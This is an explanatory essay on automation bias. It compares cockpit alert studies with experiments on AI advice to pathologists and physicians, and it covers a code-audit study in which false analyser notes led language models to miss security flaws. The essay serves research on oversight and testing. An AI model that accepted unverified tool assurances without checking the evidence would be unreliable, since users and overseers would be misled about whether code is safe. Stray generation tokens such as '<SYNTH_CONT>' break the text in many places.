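Researchers could test whether a confirmation step works by giving three groups of crews nearly identical engine-fire checklists. One group would use the ordinary version. The second would have to read out the engine's temperature and another independent indication of fire before cutting off the fuel. The third would have to read out two irrelevant numbers at the same point. Researchers would need this third group to tell whether a fall in wrong shutdowns came from checking the indications or only from the delay, since a few extra seconds might be enough for a crew to notice that the other engine was failing.

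The readings would have to come before the first irreversible action, even when crews perform that action from memory. At Kegworth, the crew settled on the wrong engine before starting a checklist, so a step halfway through it would probably have come too late to change their minds.

Some crews in each group would get a false alert for a healthy engine, and others would get a real fire. Some of the real fires should not yet have raised the temperature, because those are the cases in which a confirmation step could do harm. If half of the crews with the ordinary checklist shut down the healthy engine, detecting a fall to a quarter would take about 58 crews per group. If 95 per cent of crews normally shut down a burning engine, showing that the confirmation step lowers that figure by no more than ten percentage points would take another 59 or so per group. The whole trial would need about 350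 crews.

The trial should then continue with another set of crews, who would see their first false alert only after several training sessions in which the alert and the readings had always agreed. Billings's examples suggest that pilots' habits change after long experience with a reliable system. By then, crews might be reading the numbers aloud without comparing them with the alert, and a trial that ended after the first session would miss this.

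## Whether the cockpit findings extend to AI advice

A doctor who asks an AI language model for a diagnosis is in a similar position to a pilot who sees an engine fire message. Like the message, the model's answer is prominent and usually right, and checking it against the other evidence takes effort. If the cockpit findings carry over, some doctors will follow a wrong answer even when the patient's symptoms contradict it.

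Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that AI advice can cause errors like those found in cockpits. They provide much less evidence of how often this occurs, and they do not compare AI advice with a conventional alert on the same task.

### How AI advice differs from an alert

The best evidence that effort matters is a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Participants labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and people with a favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. Because the extra work was in making the correction, some participants may have noticed an error but left it uncorrected.

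There are also good reasons to doubt that the cockpit findings carry over. The message "Left engine fire" comes with no explanation, while a language model can explain its answer, and a weak explanation may make the reader suspicious. Pilots learn one response to a fire message, which they can carry out almost automatically. AI advice changes with every question, so users have less chance to form that kind of habit.

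The third difference is that a pilot who doubts the fire message can check a temperature gauge with its own sensor, while someone who asks a language model about an unfamiliar illness may have nothing to compare the answer with. If that person accepts a wrong answer, they have been misinformed but have not made a commission error, because no other evidence available to them contradicted it. Only experiments in which people had contradicting evidence can test whether the cockpit findings extend to AI advice.

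The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Results from one setting, such as the 1998 study in which every pilot obeyed a false fire message, may therefore not apply to another.

### Pathologists who changed their estimates

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Twenty-five were pathologists, two were residents, and one was a non-physician who worked with such samples. They first judged 20 images without AI, then judged the same images at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images had a ten-second countdown. The AI was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on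 the rest.

The contrary evidence here was the image itself. Pathologists normally estimate by eye because counting the cells, though more accurate, takes too long for routine work.

The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent, a threshold that matters for one kind of genetic test. In 38 of the 560 AI-aided estimates, or 7 per cent, a participant whose unaided estimate had been correct moved to the wrong side of the threshold, where the AI's estimate also fell.

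This 7 per cent is a share of all aided estimates, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. If only 100 of the 560 estimates combined a correct first judgement with wrong advice, the participants would have abandoned a correct judgement in 38 per cent of those cases. But nobody repeated the task without the AI, and people who estimate by eye can give different answers two weeks apart, so some of the 38 estimates might have changed anyway.

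The AI reduced the mean error of participants' estimates from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Yet participants followed the AI to the correct side of the threshold 29 times and to the wrong side 38 times. That difference could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.33), but it shows that a lower average error does not guarantee better decisions at the threshold.

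Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 estimates each. The resulting errors were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 percentage points instead of 19.4, and Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes the bias more severe. With only 19 cases in each condition, this difference could also be chance (p ≈ 0.19, treating the estimates as independent). The evidence that people relied on the AI more under time pressure is stronger. On a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it), their reliance averaged 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without (p = 0.017).

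More experienced participants relied on the AI less. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a similar pattern in an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Accuracy fell from 79.7 per cent with correct suggestions to 19.8 per cent with wrong ones among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. In the 1998 cockpit study, however, the more experienced pilots missed more of the silent failures. Those were omission errors, and experience may help more when there is a specific suggestion to judge.

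### Physicians who received wrong diagnoses

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan in summer 2025. The 44 physicians had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional resources. Half of them got the recommendations unaltered. The other half got recommendations that the researchers had deliberately made wrong in three of the six cases.

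| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the differences were 14.0 and 18.3 percentage points. These are averages over all six cases, and both groups had good advice on three of them. If the groups did equally well on those three, the adjusted gap in reasoning scores on the other three was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably even larger.

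Not all of this gap is automation bias, because the comparison group had correct advice on the same cases. A physician who could not have solved a case alone would score well with correct advice and badly with wrong advice, but the wrong advice would not have replaced a sound judgement. A third group with no advice would have shown how much of the gap came from wrong advice misleading physicians and how much from the loss of correct advice.

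All of the physicians faced wrong advice in a second trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and put deliberate errors in the recommendations for three of them. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light with a numerical rating of the advice, averaged across three language models from different families. Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

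This resembles the icing experiment in which displaying the aid's confidence reduced stalls. But the trial may overstate how well the traffic light works. The researchers planted the errors, so other models were unlikely to make the same ones. When a language model makes an error of its own, models trained on similar material may make it too, and the light would then be green. The physicians also received both additions together, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the traffic light.

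### When the advice brings its own evidence

The reasons that come with AI advice can help people catch its mistakes or make the mistakes more convincing. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found signs of both. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions on skin disease. After each answer, they saw the choice of an AI system called CORA and the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. They had to rate whether each passage supported CORA's answer before keeping or changing their own.

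The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. In 48 decisions, the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong. The physicians kept their correct answer in 31 of these and abandoned it in 17.

| The physician's view of the citations | Kept a correct answer when CORA was wrong | Adopted CORA's answer when it was right and theirs was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported CORA | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
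| None supported CORA | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |

The physicians had to judge every passage, so they can't have gone wrong simply by failing to open the evidence. They mostly resisted wrong advice when its citations looked irrelevant, and mostly accepted it when a citation seemed to support it. The false fire message in the 1998 study had no such support, since none of the five other fire indicators appeared. AI advice can therefore be harder to reject than an alert, because it can come with apparent confirmation. That confirmation isn't independent, because the same system chose both the passages and the answer.

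The physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so their ratings may partly reflect how convincing they already found that answer. The researchers also did not assign good and bad citations at random, and 48 decisions is a small sample.

These physicians lost more correct answers by relying on CORA too little than by relying on it too much. They failed to adopt its answer in 61 cases where it was right and they were wrong, and they gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in 17 cases. CORA was right on about 88 per cent of the 192 questions that three physicians rated, so a physician who always followed it would probably have scored higher than these physicians did. As with Skitka's students, always following the advice would have produced a good average score but given no protection when the advice was wrong.

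### AI systems as users of automated tools

Language models now also use automated tools, which puts them in the operator's position. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested whether models make the operator's mistakes. The models had to decide whether a piece of code contained a security flaw, using the code itself and notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. A note might be a claim that the code checks a number's size before using it.

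The code came from pairs of functions, one with a flaw and one in which programmers had fixed it. Liu and Gao wrote false notes for some of the functions, either assuring the model that a flawed function had the missing check or warning that a fixed function lacked the new one. The model could refute either kind of note by reading the code, which served as the independent gauge. Liu and Gao compared the results with those for true notes about the same operations, so any difference came from the notes being false. The study used 916 pairs, eleven model configurations from four companies and 16,572 audits.

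A model called deepseek-chat found 75 per cent of 83 flawed functions when given true notes, but only 64 per cent when given false assurances (p = 0.012). False alarms instead improved its accuracy on 67 fixed functions, from 67 to 79 per cent. An alarm apparently prompted the model to look for the supposedly missing check, which it then found. In its answers, the model disputed 80 per cent of the false alarms but only 28 per cent of the false assurances.

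Liu and Gao then repeated the test on seven new models, after fixing their prediction in advance. False assurances significantly lowered detection in four of them, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations.

The models therefore made a different mistake from the pilots in the 1998 study, who all obeyed a false alarm. The models' mistake is closer to trusting a checklist item marked green, which fits the view of Mosier and colleagues that automation discourages information gathering. The task may also partly explain why the models resisted alarms, since a code auditor, unlike a pilot with a possible engine fire, loses little by taking time to check.

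False assurances may simply be harder to refute than false alarms, since it is harder to establish that a check is absent than to find one that exists. Liu and Gao tested this by having deepseek-chat verify each claim separately. It refuted 76 per cent of the false assurances and 79 per cent of the false alarms, so in most cases the model could have caught the false assurance but had not checked it. Difficulty still played some part, since in 57 pairs with both kinds of false note, the model refuted every false claim about 48 of the fixed functions but only 36 of the flawed ones.

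They also tried eight ways of reducing the errors. The table shows how much each one changed deepseek-chat's accuracy on flawed functions with false assurances, in percentage points. The first four rows and the last four come from different sets of code, so small differences between them mean little.

| Change to the audit | First test | Test on new code |
|---|---|---|
| Present assurances as claims to verify | +18 | +8, not significant |
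| Tell the model to quote the code before relying on a note | +11, not significant | |
| Remove the assurances | No effect | |
| Print the cited line of code beside each note | No effect | |
| Check notes separately and withhold refuted ones | +6 | |
| Check notes separately and show which ones the code contradicts | about +13 | +12 |
| Judge the code first, then reconsider with the notes | +5 | |
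| Judge the code first, then see the separately checked notes | +6 | |

Printing the line of code that contradicted the false note had no effect. Instructions inside the audit did not work reliably either, much as the word "Verify" on the screen made no difference to Skitka's students. The best result came from a separate check against the code, with the contradictions spelled out for the model. This resembles the confirmation step that a checklist could require before an engine shutdown.

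The separate check did not significantly improve every model's accuracy. For qwen-plus, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the gain was 6 points (p = 0.13). The effect of false assurances also varied from one set of code to another. They had no effect on qwen-plus in the first set but lowered its detection by 11 points in a later one. For deepseek-chat, the drop in that later set was 6 points and not significant.

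### AI assistants for pilots

Researchers have built AI assistants for pilots, but there appears to be no published experiment in which one of them, or an AI-written checklist, contradicted an aircraft's instruments. *LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model connected to a flight simulator. The model uses live flight data, weather and the aircraft's manuals to recommend what the pilot should do. The paper presents a demonstration but no trial with pilots. Such an assistant would take in a false sensor reading along with the other data, and could base a persuasive explanation on it.

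In the closest test with pilots, *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024), 32 professional pilots decided where to land when they could not reach their destination. One version of the study's tool recommended up to three airports. Another gave no recommendations but continuously marked possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, even before anything went wrong. A third did both, and a fourth had no AI.

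Zhang and colleagues expected continuous support to lead to less over-reliance on the AI than recommendations, but also to slower decisions. They found that continuous support helped pilots think beyond the system's limits, and that adding recommendations to it made their decisions faster. The pilots were choosing an airport, which allows more time than an engine fire just after takeoff and has no single set response. The result is therefore weak evidence of how pilots would treat an AI's advice to shut down an engine.

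*AeroCopilotBench* (2026) puts language models in the pilot's place and evaluates them on emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit. A benchmark like this could present a false fire message alongside normal engine readings and record which readings the model requests before it acts.

### What a fair test would need

To find out whether people treat AI advice as pilots treat an alert, researchers would have to give both to similar people on the same task. Four groups of pilots would fly a simulator in which the right engine is failing and the left engine's gauges read normal. The first group would see only the alert "Left engine fire". The second would see an AI's advice to shut down the left engine, and the third would see the same advice with reasons. The fourth would get no alert or advice, to show how often pilots choose the wrong engine by themselves.

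The reasons would have to vary in quality. Chanda and colleagues propose pairing correct and incorrect answers with evidence that supports them, evidence that is only on the same topic, evidence that contradicts them, or no evidence. On the flight deck, one explanation might cite only the fire detector, while another might wrongly state that the engine's temperature is high, which the pilot could disprove by checking the gauge.

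Wrong advice would also have to be rare, because people who often meet errors may well become suspicious. In the second physician trial, half of the advice was wrong. The pilots should use the assistant for weeks before it makes its first mistake, and only their response to that mistake should count. With one observation per pilot, the study would need about 170 pilots per group to detect a difference between wrong-shutdown rates of 50 and 35 per cent.

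The test should also run in real time. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, most randomised studies of language-model advice to physicians have used written cases or structured tasks, in which the facts do not change while the physician is thinking. Pausing the simulator when a pilot reaches for the engine controls would help show whether the pilot had overlooked or discounted the normal readings.

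Researchers could give language models the same test, with the model in the operator's role. Besides a false fire alert, the test should include a false report that a real fire is out, because the code auditors made mistakes when a tool's output indicated that nothing was wrong.
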